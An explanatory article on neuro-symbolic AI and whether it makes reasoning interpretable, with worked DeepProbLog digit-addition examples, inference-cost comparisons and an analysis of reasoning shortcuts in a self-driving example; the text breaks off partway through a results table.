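# Neuro-symbolic AI: the case that it makes advanced reasoning interpretable, the evidence, and its place in national AI strategies

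## What neuro-symbolic AI is and why it is expected to be interpretable

Neuro-symbolic AI, also written neurosymbolic AI, is a family of methods that combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Typically, a network turns a photograph or a sentence into named facts, and a logic program works out what follows from them.

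Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the mid-1950s until the mid-1990s. Neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s and now underlie chatbots and image generators. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, treats handwritten rules and statistical learning as the first two of "three waves" of AI, and some advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the two, present it as the third. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, in Scientific American, reports that papers on neuro-symbolic AI multiplied from about 2021. It also cites a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most of the members who responded thought that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Advocates hope that neuro-symbolic systems will need less training data and reason more soundly. Because of how the two parts work,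 they also expect that people will be able to inspect these systems and hold them to rules.

### Networks and rules

A neural network is a model that learns its behaviour from training data and stores it in numerical weights that people cannot read directly. For example, an image classifier at a recycling plant receives a photograph of each item on the belt as a grid of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a score for each label, such as 0.93 for battery, 0.05 for can and 0.02 for bottle. Engineers supplied thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusted the weights a little at a time until the scores matched the labels, without anyone writing down what a battery looks like. A large language model, the basis of current general-purpose AI systems, is a neural network trained to predict text.

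A symbolic system is a program that draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules by logic, search or calculation. The plant might give one these three rules:

- If an item is a battery, it is hazardous.
- If an item is hazardous, it goes to the locked bin.
- If an item is glass and is not hazardous, it goes to the glass bin.

When an item is identified as a battery, the program infers that it is hazardous and sends it to the locked bin. The record of these steps is called a trace. A worker can read the trace, object to it, and change where hazardous items go without collecting new photographs.

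But the rules can't process a photograph. Somebody has to supply "battery" as a fact, and a musical greeting card with a battery glued inside will probably end up in the wrong place because no rule mentions such cards. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this brittleness as a severe limit on symbolic AI, along with computing time that becomes unmanageable in complex settings. Writing rules for raw images is hopeless because even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, an example from Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), has 2^256 possible states. Common sense is hard to write as rules because general statements have exceptions. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense, holds more than 25 million statements, including that people love their children. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling pointed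 out to the journal Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that not all people do.

Networks tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, even when they score well on familiar ones. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give examples from Sudoku. SATNet, a learned solver, solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 digits given, as in training, but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a later network, solved 89.5% of the sparser puzzles, and a better model may close the gap. Kong, Zhang and Liu also object that accuracy is an average, so whatever the model, even 99.9% accuracy doesn't establish that a particular answer is correct.

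Their counterexample is NeurASP, in which a network only identifies the digits in an image of a Sudoku puzzle. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or determines that none exist, then fills in the grid. NeurASP needed 25 training examples where a purely neural rival needed 216,000, and its solutions always obey the rules of Sudoku. The comparison is uneven because programmers gave NeurASP the rules, while its rival had to learn them. Kong and colleagues reply that being able to supply the rules is the whole advantage. NeurASP can still make errors, because if the network misreads a digit, the solver applies the rules correctly to the wrong puzzle.

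### Ways of joining the two

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted combinations of neural and symbolic parts into six types, which he labels by the position of each part. Most of the systems that people argue about use one of four designs.

- A network feeds concepts to a reasoner. A concept is a named intermediate value, such as "battery" or "digit 3", that the neural part passes to the symbolic part. NeurASP does this. Kautz's label is Neuro | Symbolic.
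- Engineers add rules to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that breaking a rule counts as an error. Logic Tensor Networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, are an example. Kautz groups them with other networks that take their shape from rules.
- A language model calls a solver or a proof checker. In a system named Logic-LM, the model translates a word problem into logical formulas, a step known as formalisation, and a solver computes the answer. A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. This comes nearest to Kautz's Neuro[Symbolic].
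- A network guides a symbolic search. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, searched a tree of legal moves while its network picked out the promising branches. Kautz writes this Symbolic[Neuro].

In one of his two remaining types, a symbolic program only produces training data for a network. The other is the ordinary language model, which takes in words and produces words.

These designs differ in whether anyone can still find the rules once the system is running, and a small calculation shows how. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, describe neuro-symbolic inference as adding up, over every possible assignment of values to the symbols, a logical term multiplied by a belief term. For a finite number of assignments this is

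F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all ω.

Here φ is the rule and ω is one assignment. l equals 1 if ω satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not, and b is the weight the network gives to ω. (The general definition replaces the sum with an integral.) Their example is the rule that a person is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication, and a network estimates all three facts from a camera in a mathematics department. Suppose it gives 0.9 for happy, 0.6 for coffee and 0.1 for publication, and the three are independent. Only one of the eight assignments breaks the rule, the one in which the person is happy but has neither. Its weight is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324, so the rule holds with probability 0.676.

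A program can carry out this sum every time it runs, which lets a user inspect the rule, the concepts and their probabilities. Alternatively, engineers can use the sum only in training, a method called semantic loss. They add −ln 0.676, about 0.39, to the network's error, which pushes the weights towards obeying the rule. Belle and Marcus observe that this does essentially the same thing during training as DeepProbLog, a system that keeps its logic program. After training, however, semantic loss leaves the rule only implicit in the network's weights, and Belle and Marcus warn that the network may not obey it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, count this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit, because otherwise a user cannot see how the predicted symbols led to the answer.

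Researchers can try to extract rules from a trained network, and they measure success by fidelity, which is how closely the extracted rules match the network's behaviour. d'Avila Garcez, a founder of the field, defines it in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) as a cycle of inserting and extracting rules. But he calls extraction from networks as large as language models "daunting", and perhaps impossible.

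Guided search and solver calls apply explicit rules to only part of the work. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, finds proofs that Lean then verifies. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma (an intermediate result). With Logic-LM, users can inspect the solver's steps but not the translation into logic. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), attaching a solver to a language model provides less interpretability than extracting rules from a network, but stronger guarantees of correctness.

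### Whether a language model with tools counts

Some researchers do not accept that a language model becomes neuro-symbolic by calling tools. De Smet and De Raedt use the term in what they regard as its original, stricter sense, a principled integration of neural learning with logic. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in their survey in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, include only networks combined with components such as solvers, logical rules or schemas of states and actions. They complain that papers often use the term for methods with no structured symbolic part.

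Chiatti and colleagues define neuro-symbolic AI much more broadly. They accept any computer program as the symbolic component, so a chatbot that writes and runs a few lines of Python qualifies. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is neuro-symbolic. His evidence is leaked source code with a 3,167-line kernel that consists largely of nested if-then conditions, with 486 branch points. In d'Avila Garcez's middle position, a language model qualifies if the code it generates is then run, but not merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols. Kautz's scheme does include that second case. In a footnote to their joint paper, Belle and Marcus ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a solver, but they do not answer the question.

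On the broad reading, the coding agents count among neuro-symbolic AI's successes, but they give much less support to the claim that it is interpretable. The 486 conditions that Marcus counted control the loop around the language model, and a reader who understood all of them would still not know why the model wrote one line of code and not another. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, similarly argues that the usual way of building tools that join language models to automated reasoning loses the strong guarantees of traditional symbolic algorithms. The most useful test seems to come from Kong and colleagues, who accept tool-using models as neuro-symbolic but say that such a model regains correctness only if the tool's result is the source of truth. If the model is free to overrule the solver, running the solver gives the user no assurance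 that the answer is correct.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The terms "interpretable", "explainable", "controllable" and "verified" need to be distinguished, even if no usage is standard, because writing about neuro-symbolic AI tends to treat each as implying the others.

A system is interpretable if a person can read its own working and follow how it gets from input to output. It is explainable if somebody can produce an account of its output, possibly afterwards and with a separate tool. Such an account is a faithful explanation only if it describes the computation that produced the output. Delvecchio and colleagues distinguish methods whose rules constrain the output from methods that reconstruct a plausible route to it afterwards. A language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer, may well be an unfaithful explanation. Zhang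 and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, separate a description of the mechanism, which helps designers check a model, from comprehensibility, which concerns what the output means to its user.

A system is controllable if people can change its behaviour predictably, such as by editing a rule, correcting a concept or blocking an action. Marra and colleagues stress the difference between encouraging a model to comply, as a training penalty does, and enforcing compliance with a separate layer that checks, repairs or rejects what the model proposes. Such a layer is called a shield when it is placed around a system that takes actions. Control does not require interpretability, because a shield can block a dangerous action by a network that nobody understands.

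The last item is proof that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what it must or must not do. Assurance is the general word for evidence or proof that a system meets a stated requirement. Proof is its strongest form, and testing is a weaker one. AlphaProof's finished proofs meet their specification, although its choice of steps is opaque. Conversely, the three recycling rules are perfectly readable, but one careless edit could make them send batteries to the glass bin.

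### The argument and the questions it raises

With those distinctions in place, the case for expecting interpretability can be written out as premises and a conclusion.

1. The neural part passes on concepts whose names a person understands.
2. The symbolic part computes the output from those concepts, by explicit rules, and from nothing else.
3. The computation leaves a trace that a person can follow.
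4. Therefore a person can find out why the system gave its output, and can change or enforce what it does by correcting a concept or editing a rule.

Marra and colleagues also regard neuro-symbolic models as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and that both parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a symbolic step in the middle of the process gives people a readable checkpoint at which to intervene, whereas tools that analyse a network after the fact can be applied only once the output exists. In Yang's example, a system that handles a customer's refund request exposes the refund amount so that an auditor can correct it before the refund is paid.

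Even if every premise holds, the explanation covers only the symbolic half. The trace at the recycling plant shows the steps from "battery" to "hazardous" to the locked bin, but not what in the photograph produced "battery". Marra and colleagues concede that the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not account for how the network arrived at its symbols. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) therefore proposes explaining the final component first, then working backwards to explain its inputs until the explanation reaches the network.

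Most published systems also fail to satisfy the premises. Zhang and Sheng graded 191 studies by whether a person could read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and how the system decides. They put 74 in the lowest category, where both are implicit, and 110 in the next, where both are partly explicit. Only seven ranked higher, and the survey concludes that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined". Their standard is strict. The lowest category includes a system that extracts named concepts such as colour and shape and applies written rules to them, because a network does the extracting. A more lenient grader would rate some studies higher. However, the grades are based on reading papers about the models, without testing whether anyone could use the explanations, and such tests could equally lower some grades.

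Each step of the argument can fail separately, which gives five questions to ask of any particular system.

1. Do the concepts mean what their names say? Training often checks only the final answer, which leaves room for a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives right answers and satisfies the rules while the concepts carry unintended meanings. The trace then reads well and is misleading.

2. Is the output computed from the concepts? Where the rules entered only through the training objective, the answer is generally no. In other designs one can test it by changing a concept by hand and checking whether the output changes as the rules require. Yang makes this kind of intervention part of the definition of an interpretable model.

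3. Can people follow and use the trace? Readable symbols do not guarantee a readable argument. Solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, as Marra and colleagues note with approval, and no one will read through a derivation of that size. Whether a shorter trace helps a person catch an error is a matter for experiment.

4. Does an imposed rule hold? A penalty in training makes violations rarer. A check at run time can exclude them, but only relative to the formal specification and to what the network reports. A ban on batteries in the glass bin fails the moment the classifier labels a battery "bottle".

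5. What does it cost in performance, computation or labour? The sum in De Smet and De Raedt's definition runs over every assignment, and 20 yes-or-no concepts already give more than a million. Shortcuts exist for well-structured problems, though exact calculation remains intractable in the worst case and approximation can weaken the guarantees. People also have to write the rules. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, says that adding a manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", because methods that exploit data and computing power have repeatedly overtaken handmade knowledge.

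Adding symbolic rules can also reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, combines a network that recognises objects with a symbolic algorithm that answers questions about their positions. She says in the same Scientific American reprint that a neural network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, and that her system needs a tenth as many. It is uncertain how far this reduction extends to messier problems. Delvecchio and colleagues found a trend in the field towards synthetic datasets and toy tasks tailored to the method being proposed, and left those results out of their comparisons.

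## Adding handwritten digits with DeepProbLog

Adding handwritten digits is the field's best-known toy task, and it is small enough to work through by hand. A system receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and is trained only on their sum, without being told which digit either image shows. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced a programming language of that name and tried it on this task. DARPA has since treated the language as a model for systems it wants to fund.

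### From two images to a probability

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities. A ProbLog programmer might write that a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, add rules about what sets off the alarm, and ask how likely Mary is to phone. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a kind of fact whose probability comes from a neural network instead of from the programmer. The program for addition then needs two lines:

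```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate `digit`. It passes an image to a network, here called `reader`, which returns a probability for each of the ten digits, with the probabilities summing to 1. The second line is the rule that images A and B add up to Sum if A shows some digit M, B shows some digit N, and M + N is Sum.

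Suppose the network reads image A as 3 with probability 0.8 and as 8 with probability 0.2, and image B as 5 with probability 0.9 and as 0 with probability 0.1. (A real network would also assign small probabilities to the other digits.) The program treats the two readings as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities.

| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
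| 8 + 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 13 |
| 3 + 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 3 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 8 |

Two readings give 8, so P(sum = 8) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The reading 3 + 5 accounts for 0.72/0.74 of that probability, or about 97%. This calculation uses De Smet and De Raedt's sum, with the logical term selecting the pairs of digits that add up to 8.

DeepProbLog avoids listing the pairs each time by compiling the question into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications with the network's probabilities at its inputs. It first drops whatever cannot affect the answer (for a sum of 1, every digit above 1) and turns the rest into a logical formula. In the circuit, each "or" in the formula becomes an addition and each "and" becomes a multiplication. The circuit for a given sum is the same for all images, so the system can store 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18,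 and reuse them throughout training.

### How a sum teaches the network to read

If the correct sum is 8, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would be 0 if the system had been certain of the answer. Training needs to know how this loss responds to each of the network's outputs. Writing a₃ for the probability that A is a 3, and so on, the probability of the correct sum is

P = a₃b₅ + a₈b₀.

P therefore changes with a₃ at the rate b₅ = 0.9, and with a₈ at the rate b₀ = 0.1. Since the loss is −ln P, dividing by −P gives the two gradients:

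- for a₃, −0.9/0.74 ≈ −1.22
- for a₈, −0.1/0.74 ≈ −0.14

Both are negative, so raising either probability would reduce the loss, but raising the probability of 3 would reduce it nine times as fast. The network can't raise both, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Its last layer converts raw scores into probabilities. Once the gradient is calculated back through that layer, a training step raises the score for 3 and lowers the score for 8 by the same amount. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, then carries the correction back to the weights.

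The preference for 3 depends entirely on the network already assigning a high probability to B being a 5. If every digit instead has probability 0.1, as at the start of training, a sum of 8 implies only that neither image is a 9. But a sum of 0 or 18 determines both digits, and a sum of 1 or 17 leaves only their order open. These cases presumably help the network learn the rest. In *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a later system on the same task, the network learned to read about 97% of digits correctly from sums alone. With weaker feedback, the learned digits can take on unintended meanings, which the next case covers.

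### The rule need not be differentiable

Although training follows gradients, the symbolic part does not have to be differentiable, meaning that its output need not change smoothly as its input changes. Marra and colleagues list the belief that it must be among the common misconceptions about the field. Adding whole numbers is not differentiable, since there is no digit slightly larger than 3. The gradients above still exist because the addition rule only decided which products of the network's probabilities went into the total. The total is therefore a polynomial in those probabilities, which is differentiable. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues show in *DPNL* (2026) that the symbolic part can be any deterministic program over a finite set of values.

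The network can also be trained without differentiating the probability calculation. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) use the correct sum to work out how likely each reading of an image is. Given that the sum is 8, image A is a 3 with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%, and an 8 with probability 2.7%. They then train the network as though a person had labelled the image "97.3% a 3, 2.7% an 8". The symbolic program only supplies the labels, so gradients pass only through the network.

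They prove that this gives the same gradient as the standard method if the inference is exact. In the example, the new loss has gradients of −0.973/0.8 ≈ −1.22 for 3 and −0.027/0.2 ≈ −0.14 for 8, the same as before. Any inference engine can therefore produce the labels, including one that can't be differentiated. But the labels do have to be good. When Seibt and colleagues kept only the most probable reading, accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 92.5% to 33.4%, with huge differences between runs.

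### What a user can inspect and correct

A user of the finished system can read the ten probabilities for each image, the rule, and the readings that support the answer. In the example, the trace shows that A is a 3, B is a 5, and 3 + 5 is 8. If the user can see that A is an 8, they can set the probability of that reading to 1. The program then returns 13 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, without retraining. The correction is certain to take effect because the images influence the sum only through the digits.

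People can also change the rule. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a longer paper later published in a journal, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) put the network they had trained on single digits into a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, it got 93.4% of the sums right, compared with 95.2% for a system trained on two-digit numbers from the start.

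In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and added a rule that a label might be noise, with a probability the program had to learn. With 20% of the labels corrupted, it learned a noise rate of 0.212, and with 80% corrupted it learned 0.803. At 80%, the program got 73% of test sums right with this rule and 46% without it, compared with 9% for a purely neural system. The learned noise rate has a plain meaning, unlike the weights in the network.

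But the trace stops at `digit`, just as the recycling plant's stopped at "battery", so it doesn't show why the network classified the image as a 3. In the 2018 version that network has about 44,000 weights, and Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logical and neural sides as black boxes to each other. This hardly matters with digits, because anyone can look at the image and correct the network's answer. It would matter much more with a medical scan, where the user may not be able to tell whether the named concept is right.

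Longer numbers also make the full trace unreadable. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible readings, so in practice a user would look at the most probable one. That reading is a fair summary in the small example, where it accounts for 97% of the answer's probability, but it would not be if the probability were spread over thousands of readings.

### The original results and what has changed since

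The early case for DeepProbLog was largely that it needed little data. Manhaeve and colleagues compared it with a convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, which took both digit images as input and chose among the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

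As with NeurASP, the programmer supplies the rule, so DeepProbLog only has to learn ten digits, while the network alone has to learn 100 combinations of them. The difference was larger with two-digit numbers, where DeepProbLog reached 87.2% from 1,500 examples and the network reached 1.3%. The result for 300 single-digit pairs is less reliable than it appears, because its standard deviation was 25 percentage points.

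These results come from networks trained from scratch, and few people would now build a digit reader that way. An alternative is to have a general-purpose model read the digits and pass them to an ordinary program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on sums of five handwritten digits. The best system trained from sums was still 11 percentage points ahead of the best prompted model, but the gap narrowed as the prompted models got larger. A small amount of visual noise made the trained system do worse than the prompted one. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so today's gap is probably smaller.

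The addition rule and its trace work equally well when a general model is prompted to read the digits. Learning from sums alone makes most sense when developers want a small network that needs little compute, or when no general model recognises the concepts.

### Why exact inference is expensive

Two N-digit numbers together have 10^(2N) possible readings. Exact inference of this kind is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient method for that. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves intractability results for the gradient too, but finds that estimating it becomes tractable during training.

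Compiling a circuit moves most of this computation to the start. Evaluating the circuit then takes time proportional to its size, and training can reuse it thousands of times, but the size can grow exponentially. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. When Valentin and colleagues ran DeepProbLog, it handled two-digit numbers but ran out of time on three-digit ones.

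Much of the growth can be avoided for addition by working column by column, because each column has to pass only a carry of 0 or 1 to the next. Seibt and colleagues trained on 100-digit numbers in 8.5 minutes using belief propagation, an inference method that is exact on chain-like problems such as this one. Differentiating through the same inference took 36 minutes and raised peak memory from 35.5 to 90.6 gigabytes.

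Their system got only about 9% of the 100-digit sums right, but almost all of the errors seem to come from misread digits rather than faulty reasoning. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) shows that a system that reads each digit with 99% accuracy will get all 200 digits right only 0.99^200 of the time, or about 13%. The same calculation gives 92% for four-digit numbers and 74% for fifteen-digit numbers, close to the 92.5% and 74.9% that Seibt and colleagues measured.

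Arithmetic offers other exact shortcuts. Combining the distributions of two numbers to get the distribution of their sum, as in the table of four readings, is called convolution. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) uses the fast Fourier transform to cut this from about N² steps to N log N, where N is now the number of possible values. *Casper* (2026), a layer that forces a network's outputs to satisfy given constraints, reached a size of n = 1,024 on a related digit-summing task, while the other exact methods compared reached at most n = 2.

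A 9 × 9 Sudoku lacks this convenient structure. It has about 6.67 × 10^21 valid grids, and its rules link each cell to the others in its row, column and box. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no existing exact compiler can produce a usable circuit for it.

### Faster and approximate inference

The most direct remedy is to run the circuits on graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers had concluded that GPUs, which are built for large regular calculations, could not run arithmetic circuits efficiently because the circuits are irregular and sparse. KLay, a method from Maene and colleagues, sorts the nodes into layers so that a GPU can compute the nodes in each layer in parallel. One pass through the training data for single-digit addition took 242 seconds with DeepProbLog and 1.26 seconds with KLay, and the answers remain exact. KLay does not reduce the time needed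 to build the circuit, and it does not help when the circuit is too large to build.

DPNL, a method from Valentin and colleagues, avoids building the circuit. It fixes one digit at a time and uses a checking procedure to determine whether the remaining possibilities all give the target sum, all fail to give it, or are still undecided. It searches further only when they are undecided. If the target is 8 and the search tries 9 for image A, a good checker can at once reject all ten readings that begin with 9.

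The search is also an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can be stopped at any point and still return guaranteed bounds. Suppose it has confirmed 3 + 5, with probability 0.72, and ruled out 3 + 0, with probability 0.08, but has not yet checked any reading in which A is an 8. Those readings have a total probability of 0.2, so the probability of a sum of 8 must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. The midpoint, 0.82, is therefore off by at most 0.10. The true value is 0.74.

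A third approach is to train another neural network to predict the result of the inference. *A-NeSI* (2022) introduced a method of this kind. Valentin and colleagues compared its reasoning time per training example with that of their own search.

| Method | Accuracy, 4 digits | Time, 4 digits | Accuracy, 8 digits | Time, 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | timed out | – | timed out | – |
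| DPNL, exact | 83.2% | 6.13 s | timed out | – |
| DPNL, anytime | 82.7% | 0.27 s | 72.3% | 1.94 s |
| A-NeSI, prediction only | 59.3% | 0.02 s | 70.2% | 0.01 s |

Stopping early made DPNL about 23 times faster on four-digit numbers, with almost no loss of accuracy. The table understates the accuracy A-NeSI can reach on four digits, though, since its developers had reached 92.6% with many more passes through the data. All the systems trained for longer on eight digits, which is why A-NeSI does better there. Its eight-digit results were also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points against 25.7 for anytime DPNL.

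The anytime search also had some success with Sudoku. Using a network already trained to read digits, it classified 9 × 9 grids of digit images as valid or invalid with 75.7% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A-NeSI scored 72.3% with the same pretraining.

Many systems use a cruder approximation, which treats the parts of a rule as independent and multiplies their probabilities. For addition, this causes errors at the carries, because the calculation can let one column send a carry of 1 while the next receives 0. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that networks trained this way fell well behind on longer sums. Its method, APRICOT, compresses the circuit approximately but keeps the columns linked, and matched exact inference wherever exact inference was feasible. On Sudoku, which has no carries, networks trained with the crude approximation learned to read digits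 about as well as those trained with the better ones.

An approximation can therefore be adequate for training but useless to someone who wants to know the probability. On Sudoku, treating the parts of exactly compiled circuits as independent and multiplying them gave an estimate of close to zero valid grids. DPNL's bounds are safer to show to a user because the true probability is certain to lie between them, while A-NeSI offers no such guarantee. A-NeSI can produce its final answer with either the learned predictor or the symbolic program. If it uses the predictor, the addition rule no longer computes the answer, so the user has no trace to check.

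## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

The digit reader learned the right digits because almost no other reading fit the sums. Many rules constrain a model less. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses the errors that such rules allow. In its example, a self-driving car obeys its rule and takes the right action every time, but misidentifies what is on the road. Reaching the right action this way is called a reasoning shortcut, and later work on the subject often reuses the example.

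### Right actions from wrong concepts

A network receives a dashcam image and outputs concepts, including "red light" and "pedestrian". The rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise to go. Training supplies only the correct action for each image, as the digit reader's training supplied only the sum. Suppose the network learns to output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian".

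| On the road | Concepts reported | Action from the rule | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | stop |

The model's actions are all correct, so training has no errors to fix. More data would not help, because it would only add images of the same four situations. The model would also get a perfect score on a test set drawn from the same roads.

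Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance. In an emergency the ambulance may pass a red light, but it must still stop for people, so the engineers replace the rule and keep the concepts.

| On the road | Concepts reported | Action from the emergency rule | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go | go |
| Red light | red light | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | go | **stop** |
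| Both | red light | go | **stop** |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian, even though the new rule is right and the program applied it correctly. Being able to edit rules was supposed to be an advantage of neuro-symbolic systems, but here the edit makes a harmless confusion dangerous.

Before the edit, the confusion was harmless, at least for driving. In their overview of the research, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) stress that shortcuts don't reduce the accuracy of the final answers or their compliance with the rules. Someone who needs only those two things can ignore the shortcuts. They become a problem when people reuse the concepts or rely on them to understand the system.

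### Why the labels do not settle the meaning

The underlying problem is that the meaning of each concept is not identifiable. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Here, the rule and the labels allow each concept to have several meanings.

The 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues gives a way to count them. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the situation that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a situation into an action. The network gets every training label right if

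β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

The intended solution, in which α(g) = g, always passes this test. Every other α that passes is a shortcut. In the driving example, the network has to report "neither" correctly, because no other report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three situations as any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning meanings, 26 of them shortcuts. If the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only on green, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of assignments rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

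The count assumes that the network can learn any assignment, that each image has one correct set of concepts, and that each set of concepts leads to one action. It measures how ambiguous the task is, not how likely training is to end in a shortcut, because some assignments are much easier for a real network to learn than others.

Marra and colleagues give an extreme case by weakening the supervision in the previous digit task. The system receives three images but no numerical sum, and the only supervision is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

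In the original task, the known sums identify the digits if the training data cover every sum and the network reads each image separately. Each digit added to itself gives a different sum, from 0 to 18, so the network cannot swap two digits without getting a sum wrong. With fewer sums, the ambiguity returns. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of a training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every incorrect reading.

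Processing the images separately matters as much as the data. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all combinations of digits until they had 30 near-perfect models of each type. None of the models had learned a shortcut when the network processed one image at a time, but when it processed both together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models and all of those based on Logic Tensor Networks had.

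Such ambiguities often come from symmetry. If swapping two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied, the constraints do not distinguish them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which solvers can handle. According to the 2025 overview, this procedure can establish before training whether the constraints leave only the intended meanings. Ruling out swaps of two concepts is not enough, because more complicated rearrangements may still satisfy the constraints.

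### How far concepts lag behind answers

The car with two concepts is a simplified example, but researchers have measured the same effect on real driving images. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labelled with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone and used the concept labels only to check the result. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect model scores 100. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts in every situation that called for that action.

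Shortcuts explain only some of the missing points. A network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3 on concepts, so some concepts are hard to recognise, and the researchers found that the labels relevant to left turns were poor. The difference between 39.4 and 60.3 is a better estimate of how many points a model loses when it is trained on actions alone.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of tests that measures this gap more systematically. In one task, the model adds two even or two odd digits, with only some of the pairs in the training data. In another, it judges whether two pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. A third uses computer-generated traffic scenes with the actions and concepts of BDD-OIA. Each cell below gives the F1 score for the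 final answers and then for the concepts, except in the last column, which gives only the score for actions after a switch to the emergency rule.

| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Traffic scenes | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
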